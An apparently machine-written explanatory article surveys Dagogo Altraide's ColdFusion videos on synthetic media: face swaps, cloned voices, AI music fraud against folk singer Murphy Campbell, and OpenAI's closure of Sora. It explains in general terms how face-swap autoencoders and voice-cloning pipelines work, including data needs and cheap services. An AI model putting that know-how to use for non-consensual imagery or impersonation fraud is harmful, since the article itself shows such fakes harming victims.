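# Dagogo Altraide's ColdFusion videos on deepfakes and synthetic media

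## The ColdFusion channel and its early coverage of face-swapped video

ColdFusion is an Australian YouTube channel on which Dagogo Altraide publishes narrated documentaries about technology, science, history and business. Altraide, who comes from Perth, studied mechanical engineering at the University of Western Australia and marketing at Curtin University, according to Open Road Media's *Dagogo Altraide*, a publisher's biography. His video descriptions date the channel to 2009, but YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, an online profile that cites no sources, says he opened it in 2007, aged 17, with reviews of mobile phones and apps. He began making documentaries later. The channel had 1.3 million subscribers when Tubefilter interviewed Altraide for *YouTube Millionaires* (2017), and about 5.2 million by spring 2026, according to Summify's *ColdFusion*, a page of machine-generated summaries of the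 videos.

Altraide usually stays off camera and narrates over footage and stills. In *ColdFusion*, the podcast edition of the channel, he states that he creates and narrates all the videos himself. He told Tubefilter that research takes from three days for a news item to two weeks for a company history, that no scene should last more than five seconds, and that a viewer with the sound off should still have a rough idea of the subject. Under many videos he lists the reports he drew on. In the description of his 2022 video about Google engineers who thought a chatbot had become sentient, he links to six press articles and answers the question in the title with a plain no. Other descriptions have only the words "coming soon" where the sources should be.

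Synthetic media are images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. In testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee, "deepfake" was used more broadly for any text, image, audio or video that an AI system has synthesized automatically, which would include a portrait of someone who does not exist. The narrower sense suits the early debate better because people who worried about deepfakes in 2018 were mostly concerned about harm to identifiable victims.

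### The videos

Five titles bear directly on synthetic media:

- "Deepfakes – Real Consequences", online by 28 September 2018
- "AI Just Ended Music (Now it's Personal)", 30 April 2024
- "OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos", 9 April 2026 (Sora was OpenAI's video generator)
- "AI Music Scammer Gets Caught Then Hires Real Humans", spring 2026
- "YouTube is Already 20% AI Slop", 2 June 2026 ("AI slop" is low-effort AI-made content that people publish in bulk, usually for advertising money)

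The 2018 title is the only one of the five that suggests face-swapped video, and its connection to ColdFusion is unconfirmed. A visual effects blog embedded the video in a post, pixelsham's *Deepfakes* (2018), without naming its channel. The September date is that of the blog post, so the video may have been uploaded earlier. No transcript or description of the video was found, so its examples could not be checked. No warning about face swaps from that year can safely be credited to Altraide.

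Other videos may well belong on the list. TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020), an entry in a volunteer-edited database, records 283 episodes between 2017 and 2024, or 32 to 42 a year, and any of them could cover the subject without a title that suggests it. TheTVDB's *Season 2025*, a fuller record, lists 34 titles, of which eight contain the letters "AI" and none the word "deepfake". Altraide's AI videos that year dealt with companies, jobs and coding, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Apple's troubles with AI and the collapse of the start-up Builder.ai.

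Titles are a weak guide to what a video covers, however, because the same video can have more than one. The episode of 3 December 2025 appears in TheTVDB as "The Metaverse: A $70 Billion Disaster" and on Summify as "The Metaverse Only Has 900 Users". The 2025 list shows that deepfakes did not headline a video that year, but Altraide may still have discussed them in one.

Altraide discussed synthetic media on ColdFusion Collective's *Through The Web*, a podcast he presents with Tawsif Akkas. One episode has a segment of nearly four minutes on a viral AI-made image of an explosion at the Pentagon. It also covers Ron DeSantis's launch of his presidential campaign on Twitter, which dates the episode to about late May 2023. An earlier episode, *INSANE AI Phone Scams, Elon's Everything App, Airpods or iPods*, includes almost nine minutes on fraudulent phone calls. The episodes' chapter headings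 identify these topics but not what either presenter thought of them.

### How a face swap worked

In the Tubefilter interview, published on 19 October 2017, Altraide said he expected personal AI helpers, phones as powerful as PCs, glasses that mix virtual and augmented reality, and better batteries in the coming years. He did not mention faked video, and few people outside computer graphics would have. Two weeks later, on 2 November, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum, r/deepfakes, for sexual videos in which a celebrity's face replaced the performer's. A presentation published by Better Internet for Kids gives that date and adds that the user built the face-swapping tool with Keras and TensorFlow, two free machine-learning libraries. On 8 January 2018, another Reddit account announced FakeApp, a desktop program that let people who could not write code use the technique.

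A face swap is a deepfake that puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. The user first collected many pictures of both people. Software then found the face in every picture, cut it out, and turned and scaled the crop so that the eyes and mouth were always in roughly the same place.

Neural networks of two types then worked on the crops. An encoder, written E, compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder expands such a list back into a picture. The compression matters. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours already contains 12,288 numbers, and because the encoder's list is much shorter, the network cannot simply copy the picture through. It has to find an economical description of a face. The face swap used one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. Training adjusted all three networks, over many thousands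 of rounds, to make the following sum as small as possible:

|x_A − D_A(E(x_A))| + |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

Here x_A is a picture of A, and D_A(E(x_A)) is the same picture after compression and rebuilding. The bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between the two. The x_B term measures the same thing for B. D_A is therefore trained only on pictures of A, and D_B only on pictures of B, so the method doesn't need a picture of B with the same expression as A. Such matched pairs would have been nearly impossible to find for a stranger, and doing without them is a large part of why the method worked on footage taken from the internet.

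The swap itself happens after training. The program takes a frame of A, encodes it, and passes the result to B's decoder:

D_B(E(x_A))

fraud0, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud, describes this step as feeding the face into the "wrong" decoder. The output is B's face with A's expression, and the shared encoder is the reason. Since E has to describe both people with the same short list, it does best to use the list for what varies in both sets of pictures, such as the tilt of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. The shape of B's nose hardly varies from one picture of B to the next, so D_B can store it once and for all. Given the numbers for A's smile, D_B draws a smile on the only face it can draw. With a separate encoder for each person, the sum above could fall just as low, but the two lists of numbers would have nothing in common and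 B's decoder would turn A's list into a smear. The program finally pastes the new face over A's in the frame, adjusts the skin colour, softens the edge and moves on to the next frame.

Most of the faults of early face swaps follow from this design. The sum compares one picture at a time, with no term linking each frame to the one before, so faces flickered. Minimising the average difference between pixels also favours a slightly blurred face over a sharp one that is a little out of place. The swap changes only the middle of the head and leaves A's hair, ears, build and voice, so the better fakes started with a body double who already resembled the target. D_B could draw only what it had learned from B's pictures, so a turn to full profile or a hand passing in front of the mouth often made the face look fake.

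The best-known weakness of fake videos was a lack of blinking. Published photographs of public figures rarely show them with their eyes shut, so a decoder trained on those photographs had few examples of closed eyelids to learn from. *In Ictu Oculi*, a research paper from June 2018, proposed detecting fake videos by this flaw. HFS Research, a consultancy, cited it as an example of why detecting fakes is "a war of attrition". A forger could easily fix the flaw by adding pictures with closed eyes to the training data.

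FakeApp needed many pictures of each person. Users typically gathered at least several hundred, and often several thousand. A short video could supply that many, since one minute at 25 frames a second yields 1,500 frames. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so ten minutes of a person facing the camera under one lamp were less useful than a few short clips from different angles. Actors and politicians were the easiest targets because they had hours of varied footage online, but private people with busy social media accounts could be targeted too.

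Popular explanations of the period often credited a different technique, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator network makes pictures and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The Better Internet for Kids presentation explains deepfakes this way. fraud0 treats the GAN as a separate method, which is more accurate for the face swaps described here because the sum above contains no discriminator. In practice, a basic face swap needed only an ordinary reconstruction task and a decent graphics card. By 2019 forensic specialists were treating the technique as serious casework. *Analysis of “Deepfakes” Creation and Detection* (Smith and Grigoras, 2019) explains to forensic examiners how people make face swaps and what software and hardware they need.

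### Faked sexual images

Public discussion in 2018 focused mainly on two harms, sexual fakes and political ones, and the sexual harm was already happening. Specialists call it non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a person, real or faked, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Science Friday's *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future* (2018) described a December 2017 report on r/deepfakes by the technology site Motherboard. The forum's members were putting the actor Gal Gadot, the singer Taylor Swift, and their own classmates and friends into pornographic films. Reddit, which called such material "involuntary pornography", closed the forum in February 2018.

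The practice continued after the closure. Mr. Deepfakes became the world's largest website for AI-generated abuse imagery, according to 404 Media's *New Podcast Alert*, which introduces a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation series about several newsrooms' search for the person behind the site. Visitors posted fake videos of celebrities and ordinary people and traded advice on making them more realistic. The advice probably mattered as much as the hosting. A good face swap depended on choosing source pictures well and knowing when to stop training, and a forum where thousands of people discussed both would have lowered the skill each newcomer needed.

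The site closed in May 2025, when people no longer needed its tutorials. Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) describes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generating images of real people in states of undress without their consent. Grok's users only had to type a request, whereas a face swap in 2018 took a folder of pictures, a suitable video and hours of computing. Legislators have since passed laws against such images.

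*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports a UK survey, conducted from 31 May to 5 June 2024, in which 8% of respondents said they had created a deepfake and 90% expressed concern about them. The survey covered all kinds of deepfakes, so the 8% will include plenty of harmless jokes. Its respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are likely to be more comfortable with new software than the average adult, so the true share of creators may be lower. The paper also observes that members of the public, especially teenagers, are increasingly being targeted. The classmates targeted on r/deepfakes were an early sign of this, although celebrities got most of the attention.

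### Political fakes

The best-known political deepfake of 2018 was made to warn people about political deepfakes. In April that year, the news site BuzzFeed and the actor Jordan Peele released a minute-long video in which Barack Obama appears to make remarks he never made. Peele supplied the voice, an impression he had performed for years, and software altered the picture to match. A split screen then reveals Peele speaking the lines, as Good Morning America described. "We need to be more vigilant with what we trust from the internet," he tells viewers, in a clip replayed in *The deepfake detective*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist? The video had more than 4.8 million views by 11 September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018).

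The video showed that a small team with a gifted voice mimic could produce a passable fake of a president, but not that such a fake would deceive voters. It revealed the trick before the end, and its 4.8 million views measure interest in the warning. Some political forgeries that circulated as genuine in 2018 were much simpler. *Deep Fakes*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a photograph of Emma González, a Parkland school shooting survivor and gun control campaigner, tearing up a shooting target. Someone replaced the target with the US Constitution, leaving her face unaltered, and the picture went viral. A video version was more obviously fake, but it also circulated widely after the actor Adam Baldwin shared it with a quarter of a million Twitter followers.

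In 2018, many people feared a single convincing clip of a leader saying something disastrous, released at the worst moment. The 2025 fakes about Ibrahim Traoré, an army captain who seized power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022, instead praise him. New Lines Magazine found a genre of songs in which imitations of Beyoncé, R. Kelly, Burna Boy and other stars celebrate him over pictures of African flags and saluting soldiers, with views in the millions. In one video, the newly elected Pope Leo XIV appears to reply to Traoré. Emudianughe's *The rise of deepfakes and the fight for digital truth* describes another, dated 30 May 2025, in which the Nigerian politician Peter Obi seems to read Traoré an admiring letter for 49 minutes.

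Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined a speech apparently given by Traoré himself in *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*. In the video, which runs for more than 25 minutes, he appears at a podium, criticises the way Western media portray Africa, and airs conspiracy theories about the death of Thomas Sankara, a former president of Burkina Faso. One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes. Full Fact consulted specialists at the human rights group WITNESS and concluded that the speech was "almost certainly" a deepfake. Nobody in 2018 could have made a fake of that length look steady with FakeApp.

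Who made the Traoré videos is less clear. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* (2025) studied seven videos released by three YouTube channels between 15 and 24 May 2025. Two of the channels, Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant, had joined YouTube within nine days of each other that March. The third, Pan-African Dreams, had carried the fake pope video before YouTube deleted it, and its page description opened with "Welcome to …", as the other two did. HumAngle used AI language models to compare the style of the text attached to the videos and concluded that the channels probably had one source. The timing supports that conclusion. The stylistic match is weaker evidence because there were only seven samples, "Welcome to" is a very common opening, and separate operators using the same chatbot to write their descriptions could also produce similar text.

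The videos' effect on opinion is even harder to establish. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Propaganda for Burkina Faso Junta Leader* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes them as a disinformation campaign that harms communities and helps suppress dissent. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Likes and views show that the videos spread, but not whether they persuaded viewers, who may have just enjoyed a song or already admired Traoré.

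Money may explain as much of this output as politics does. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traced a coordinated network that uses synthetic news anchors, invented headlines and scripts written by language models to profit from interest in Russia's war in Ukraine. On 2 January 2026, one of its channels, Expert News, claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. An invented newsreader doesn't impersonate a real person, so such a video can mislead a very large audience without containing a deepfake.

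## Cloned voices, copied musicians and fraud

A face swap does not change a video's sound, so BuzzFeed needed Jordan Peele to voice its fake Obama. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to make speech or singing that sounds like them. The two main forms are text-to-speech cloning, in which the user types the words, and voice conversion, in which somebody speaks or sings them and the software replaces that performer's voice with the cloned one.

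### How the software copies a voice

Google researchers described an influential text-to-speech design in 2018. It chains three neural networks. The first, a speaker encoder E, turns a sample s of someone's speech into a list of 256 numbers:

e = E(s)

Training on recordings of thousands of people adjusts E until two clips of the same person give similar lists, even if the words differ, and clips of different people give dissimilar lists. The list therefore captures how a person sounds and very little of what they said.

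The second network, T, takes the list and the typed text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment:

S = T(text, e)

T is trained on transcribed recordings of many speakers, and its error is the difference between the predicted spectrogram and the real one. A spectrogram leaves out the exact position of each wave in its cycle, so a third network, the vocoder V, fills in that detail and produces the audio. The whole chain is V(T(text, E(s))).

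None of the three networks needs retraining for a new voice. The face-swap decoder of 2018 had to learn one person's face from hundreds of pictures, but these networks have already been trained on other people's speech and need the sample only to identify how the new voice compares with those. Ten seconds of calm talk contain no laugh or shout and few of the speaker's habits of emphasis, so the software substitutes something average. Many newer systems predict a sequence of audio codes instead of a spectrogram, much as a chatbot predicts words, but they still start from a text and a sample.

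Voice conversion starts from a finished performance, x. One network, C, extracts the sequence of speech sounds while discarding as much of the performer's own voice as it can. A pitch tracker, P, follows the melody. A decoder, D, then combines both with the numbers for the target's voice, e_B:

V(D(C(x), P(x), e_B))

In voice conversion, the words, timing and tune come from the performer, and the timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices on the same note) comes from the target. As with a face swap, training needs no matched pairs, because D can learn by rebuilding the target's own recordings. Voice conversion suits music because a good singer supplies phrasing that is hard to specify in text. University of York's *Jazz trio plays live with AI generated sound* describes a related technique, timbre transfer, in which a model trained on speech turns the sound of a drum kit into something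 like beatboxing.

Voice cloning can work from very short samples. VALL-E, a Microsoft research system from January 2023, used three seconds of speech, and OpenAI's Voice Engine, previewed in March 2024, used 15 seconds. Three seconds is a laboratory minimum, and longer, cleaner recordings usually give a better likeness. In 2025 the commercial service ElevenLabs recommended a minute or two for a quick copy, available on a $5-a-month plan, and at least half an hour for a closer one. Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled*, tried ElevenLabs and other cheap tools, with YouTube interviews among their source material, and concluded that the cost and skill needed for a good fake had fallen dramatically.

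Music fans were early users of cloned voices. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 collectors offered thousands of dollars for supposedly leaked Frank Ocean tracks that turned out to be AI fakes. A student's website, now called Jammable, offered 3,000 voice models, and its owner told the Financial Times in May 2023 that subscriptions cost between £1.99 and £89.99, according to Fortune (2024).

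### Suno, Udio and the 2024 episode

Altraide's video of 30 April 2024 was about a different kind of tool, services that make complete songs. TheTVDB's *AI Just Ended Music (Now it's Personal)* (2024) lists Suno and Udio as its subject and the musician and YouTube teacher Rick Beato among the experts. The only source for the video's contents is Summify's *Did AI Just End Human Made Music?*, which appears to cover the same video under a later title.

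Both services were free at the time and turned a typed description into a song with lyrics, vocals, instruments and cover art. Altraide apparently preferred Udio, built by former Google DeepMind engineers, for its cleaner sound and its handling of less common genres. He described the technology as a language model that interprets the request, combined with audio diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step until music remains. His explanation was an informed guess, because the companies had published little about their systems.

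The history in the episode went back to the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, an early computer-assisted composition, and included a 1997 experiment in which listeners mistook a music teacher's imitation of Bach for a computer's work. Their mistake is relevant to one of the concerns raised in the episode, that people would come to doubt human-made music.

Altraide's main fear in the episode was for musicians' income. He compared releasing large numbers of generated songs to printing money, with each new song reducing the value of the rest, and expected composers of stock and royalty-free music to suffer first. The comparison is loose because Spotify pays rights holders from a pool that it divides largely according to streams, so a generated song takes almost nothing from other musicians unless people or bots stream it. Stock music is more exposed, since a film-maker who needs 30 seconds of cheerful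 guitar may not care who wrote it.

Beato was less alarmed than the episode's title suggests. He expected AI to dilute the market and cut some incomes, but not to replace musicians, because people enjoy playing instruments. He also thought generated songs could eventually top the charts if listeners liked them. Others in the episode feared that such songs would dominate the charts within a decade. According to vinylculture, in *They cloned her voice*, an invented country-soul singer named Eddie Dalton held 11 places in the iTunes top 100 by April 2026, and one of his songs had spent nearly a week at number one. The iTunes chart counts purchases, and few people still buy songs, so a modest number of buyers can move a song far up the chart. Some observers also suspected manipulation.

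The worry about copyright proved justified sooner. When users based their prompts closely on existing songs, such as ABBA's "Dancing Queen", the tools could return a similar melody, rhythm and vocal delivery. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* recounts that record labels sued both companies later in 2024 and that Universal Music settled with Udio the following year. In September 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought a class action against Suno. *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) describes the suit as a challenge to the exploitation of an artist's unique identity. This complaint is closer to voice cloning than the labels' suits were, because it concerns who a song sounds like as well as which recordings trained the model.

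### Neon Oni hires a band

The main story of the spring 2026 episode, "AI Music Scammer Gets Caught Then Hires Real Humans", also involves Suno. The creator of Neon Oni, who uses the name Kage, presented it as a metal band from Tokyo. Kage generated the music with Suno, invented seven members, posted about them on social media and sold merchandise, according to ForkLog's *AI Band Neon Oni to Tour Japan with Live Musicians*. The band reached about 79,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, and one song passed 1.2 million streams.

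Fans grew suspicious because the band gave no interviews and had no traceable past. After the truth came out, Kage recruited seven Tokyo musicians to play the songs on stage and announced six concerts for March and April 2026. ForkLog reported that the main reason he gave was the excitement around the group. The live band also reached the Japanese final of Wacken Metal Battle, a contest for a place at a large German festival, according to Summa Inferno's *NEON ONI*.

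Kage deceived people by letting them believe in musicians who did not exist and selling them merchandise, though "scammer" is a harsh word for this. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he copied a particular singer, so Neon Oni was synthetic media but not a deepfake. Summify's *AI Music Scammer Gets Caught Then Hires Real Humans* indicates that the episode treated the live shows with some sympathy and compared them with cover bands and ghostwriting. The creator of Zenaya Monae, an AI-made R&B singer, also planned to hire a performer. The same episode covered the video generator Seedance 2 and Deezer's figures for detecting AI songs.

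### The Murphy Campbell case

Murphy Campbell, who also appears in the episode, lost control of her work. She sings Appalachian ballads in western North Carolina and plays banjo and dulcimer. In 2025, on her 19th birthday, she found a forgotten collection of songs from Yancey and Mitchell counties, some by distant relatives, and has been recording them since, according to WFAE's *They live in these songs* (2026). She had about 7,800 monthly listeners on Spotify, roughly a tenth of Neon Oni's audience.

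In January 2026 Campbell found songs on her Spotify profile that she had performed on YouTube but never uploaded to Spotify. She concluded that someone had made AI covers of the YouTube performances and released the covers under her name. For *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, a report for The Verge, O'Brien (2026) ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated.

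The copies of Campbell's voice were poor. She heard it deepened and auto-tuned into that of a "bro-country singer", vinylculture reports, and her fans noticed before she did. Whoever made the copies seems to have needed her name more than an accurate version of her voice. Distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services, can send a song straight to an existing artist's page, where followers will see it. Time's *AI slop is threatening musicians* (2026) reports that a fake sent to the page of another songwriter, Ormella, drew a thousand plays on its first day, worth only a few dollars. The same recording then appeared on a second artist's page under a different title. A fraudster who repeats this across hundreds of pages can make money from artists too small to have anyone monitoring their accounts.

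Better-known musicians have had the same trouble. The BBC's *Fans loved her new album. The thing was, she hadn't released one* lists Jeff Tweedy of Wilco, Father John Misty and Iron & Wine among the artists with fake releases in 2025, all apparently from the same source. Sony Music has asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 deepfakes of its artists' music. Campbell had to make such requests alone, and told O'Brien that she "became a pest".

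On 25 March 2026, the day Rolling Stone published an article about Campbell's imitators, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through the distributor Vydia. The videos never became public but served as reference files for Content ID, YouTube's automatic copyright system, which compares uploads with material that rights holders have registered. When it finds a match, the registered owner can block the video, track its audience or run advertisements on it and take the revenue, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. Campbell received a notice that she was now "sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her video of "Darling Corey".

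Nobody owns that song or "In the Pines", which dates from at least the 1870s and was also claimed. But copyright in a recording is separate from copyright in a composition, so Campbell owns her recording of "In the Pines" even though anyone may sing it. A claim against her video would have been valid only if the claimant owned the recording in it, and that recording was of Campbell's own performance.

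The ColdFusion episode apparently said that one person made the imitations and then filed the claims. According to Summify's summary, the culprit used "the same AI engine" to claim the originals, but this confuses a music generator with Content ID. The episode's version resembles Campbell's own account in a video that Rude Vulture quotes. She said that an entity called Timeless Sounds IR had uploaded the fakes, and that Vydia was now earning money from her videos. OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* also presents the events as one chain, but AI wrote that record from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

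Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) calls the claims "a separate incident". This rests on the word of Roy LaManna, Vydia's founder, who said that Vydia had no connection with Timeless Sounds IR or the fakes. He also wrote that Content ID needs an exact match, so an AI cover could not have triggered a claim against the original. He thought someone had probably noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the databases that distributors use to identify music, and registered them first.

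LaManna's argument is plausible but leaves gaps. A newly generated cover would normally differ too much from Campbell's recording to match it, but a voice-converted one might match if its maker had left her banjo track in place, because the system could match the accompaniment. Since the reference videos were never public, outsiders cannot check which kind of file they contained. More importantly, his argument concerns the method, and a person who had already copied Campbell's YouTube videos to make the fakes could have registered the same videos two months later.

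The imitations and the claims were therefore separate acts, but nobody has publicly established whether the same culprit was responsible for both. The date of the claims looks suspicious, as O'Brien noted, but it fits equally well with a second fraudster who read about Campbell in Rolling Stone and saw an easy target. The episode's account of a single culprit and Vydia's account of two unrelated ones are both possible, but neither has been proven.

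Vydia released the claims and banned the user after Campbell's video spread widely. LaManna defended the company's record, saying that only 0.02% of its more than 6 million Content ID claims had proved invalid. That is at least 1,200 invalid claims, not counting any that video owners never challenged. Challenging a claim is unappealing because the dispute goes first to the claimant. "Do you think Vydia is going to listen to me?" Campbell asked in her video. Vydia received death threats and evacuated its offices. YouTube contacted Campbell directly, and she thanked it for its support. At least one fake was still on Spotify in early April, under a second artist profile with her name. Spotify had begun testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear, but Campbell doubted it would work as promised.

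A similar case followed in November 2026. During the pandemic, Samantha Shokin had recorded 50 seconds of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. Media Nov Records, an AI music company with 500 YouTube channels, got her video removed with a copyright claim and later withdrew the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Folk musicians are easy targets for such claims because they often play the same public-domain songs and rarely have a label to register their versions.

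### Impersonation fraud

The fakes of Campbell diverted small sums from her listeners and the streaming services. In impersonation fraud, the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts and asks for money directly. No known ColdFusion documentary is mainly about cloned voices in such fraud. TheTVDB's entry for *The Fraud Chronicles* (2024) describes a 29-minute review of notorious 2023 scams, with the YouTube investigator Coffeezilla, and does not mention voices or AI. The spring 2026 episode warned that data brokers, who collect and sell personal details, expose people to scams, and recommended a service that removes such details. Altraide's podcast came closer to the subject in 2023 with its segment on AI phone scams.

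The best-documented large case involved faces as well as voices. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) before checking with head office. Hong Kong police said the criminals had probably prepared the video in advance from public footage and added cloned voices. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

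Cases like Arup's show how much a convincing fake call can cost, but not how often such calls succeed. MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026) cites a rise in reports of people using AI for disinformation and scams, from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025. The numbers come from a database of media reports, so growing press interest will account for some of the increase. They also do not separate cloned voices from other fakes.

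Official loss figures are much larger but no more specific. The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud reports from the public, counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. It sorts those scams by whom the criminal claimed to be, such as a government official, a business or a relative, and has no separate category for cloned voices. Adding one would have limited use, because someone who sent money to a caller who sounded like their grandson usually has no recording and may never learn whether the voice came from software or a good mimic.

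## Generated video, from Sora to mass-produced YouTube uploads

A model makes generated video from a text prompt or a still image, with no filmed original, whereas face swaps and cloned voices start from recordings of a particular person. Altraide covered generated video in two 2026 videos, one in April on the end of OpenAI's Sora and one in June on the cheaply made uploads that video generators have brought to YouTube. This report relies mainly on machine-made summaries for what he said in both.

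### How a diffusion model makes video

Most video generators use diffusion, the technique Altraide described for music in 2024. To train one, engineers take a real clip, mix random noise into it and have a neural network predict the noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean clip, written as a long list of numbers, ε is an equally long list of random numbers, and x_t is the mixture at step t. The weight ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.25, the mixture contains 0.5 of the clip and about 0.87 of the noise. The network receives x_t, the step number and a caption c, and training adjusts it to make the squared error as small as possible:

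‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clip, because the first equation rearranges to give x_0 once ε is known. To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise, and the network predicts the noise in it as if it contained a clip. That prediction yields a rough guess at the clip. The program mixes the guess with slightly less noise than before and repeats the process, typically for a few dozen steps. A single step would give a blur, because the lowest-error guess from pure noise is an average of all the clips that might fit the prompt. Over many steps, the broad layout settles first and fine texture last.

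To make the result follow the prompt closely, many systems run the network twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

A w above 1 pulls the clip towards the prompt. Too high a value produces garish colours and less variety.

Video is harder to generate than still pictures because the frames have to be consistent with each other. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contains 300 frames and about 830 million numbers. If a model made each frame separately, every frame might look plausible while a jacket changed colour from one to the next. Early face swaps flickered for a similar reason. Newer models remove noise from the whole clip at once. An encoder compresses the clip, the program cuts the result into blocks that each cover a small area for a few frames, and the network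 compares every block with every other. A woman who walks behind a van can then emerge in the same coat. These comparisons take a lot of computation, since doubling the length of a clip doubles the number of blocks and quadruples the number of comparisons.

OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that simple object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while out of sight, emerged in the first Sora as the company put more computing power into training. Sora 2 added synchronized dialogue and sound effects.

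Hany Farid, who specializes in detecting manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, explained on WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* why the user doesn't need a filmed original. He gave the example of a unicorn walking down Times Square. The training footage probably doesn't include that scene, but it includes the parts, and a model that has learned what each part looks like can combine them. The companies still need an enormous amount of filmed video for training, which Farid said they had collected from the internet both legally and illegally.

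### The end of Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and released Sora 2, with a social app, on 30 September 2025. Users could put themselves and consenting friends into short clips, so the app could make deepfakes as well as invented scenes. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist, let anyone on the app use her face as an experiment. She told WBUR that strangers made around a hundred videos with her face, including fetish videos that stayed within the ban on explicit sexual content.

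The app passed a million downloads in five days. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, in what Fortune (2026) described as a three-year deal. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app stopped working on 26 April, and the service for outside developers was due to close on 24 September.

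A Geeky Gadgets article about Altraide's video says the Sora app closed "just 103 days after launch" and dates the launch to early 2025. Both are wrong. The app launched on 30 September 2025, and its closure was announced 175 days later, on 24 March 2026. Disney and OpenAI announced their deal 103 days before the closure announcement, on 11 December 2025, so the writer probably counted from the deal instead of the launch. The mistake may not be Altraide's.

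digifella's *OpenAI Sora's Demise*, a machine summary, lists the five causes the episode gave for the closure: computing costs, weak revenue, a change of strategy, legal risk and competition. The most striking numbers concern the first two. According to Summify's *OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos*, Altraide cited costs of up to $15 million a day, from Forbes, and lifetime revenue of $2.1 million, from TechCrunch.

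Forbes made its estimate in late 2025, soon after the launch, and Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* explains the calculation. Forbes assumed that a quarter of the app's 4.5 million users posted ten videos a day, then multiplied the resulting 11.3 million videos by $1.30 each. The $1.30 came from an analyst at the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, who assumed that each clip took 40 minutes of processor time, rented at just under $2 an hour. A second analyst said this "seems reasonable", according to Forbes's video version on Dailymotion.

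The weakest part of Forbes's $15 million-a-day estimate is the number of clips. Forbes assumed that 1.1 million people posted every day and averaged ten clips each. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in figures relayed by Kotaku, that Sora's total daily users peaked at 1 million before falling below 500,000, and that it was losing about $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users, which is much more plausible. The Journal's $1 million figure came from one unnamed person and measures a loss, so the cost was somewhat higher. Even so, $15 million a day looks far too high for most of the app's life.

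The revenue figure is too low. The $2.1 million is the analytics firm Appfigures' estimate of in-app purchases, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT plans that included it. Developers also paid OpenAI $1 or more for each ten-second clip. The episode compared a high estimate of Sora's costs with only a fraction of its income. Sora still lost money on any of these figures, and Bill Peebles, who ran it, had called its economics "completely unsustainable" months before the closure.

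Summify's account also describes Disney investing $1 billion and then withdrawing it, but Disney had only agreed to invest, and a source told Axios that no money changed hands. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* reported that the deal ended before users could make anything with Disney's characters. The episode correctly described the closure as a surprise to Disney, which had about an hour's warning, according to Kotaku.

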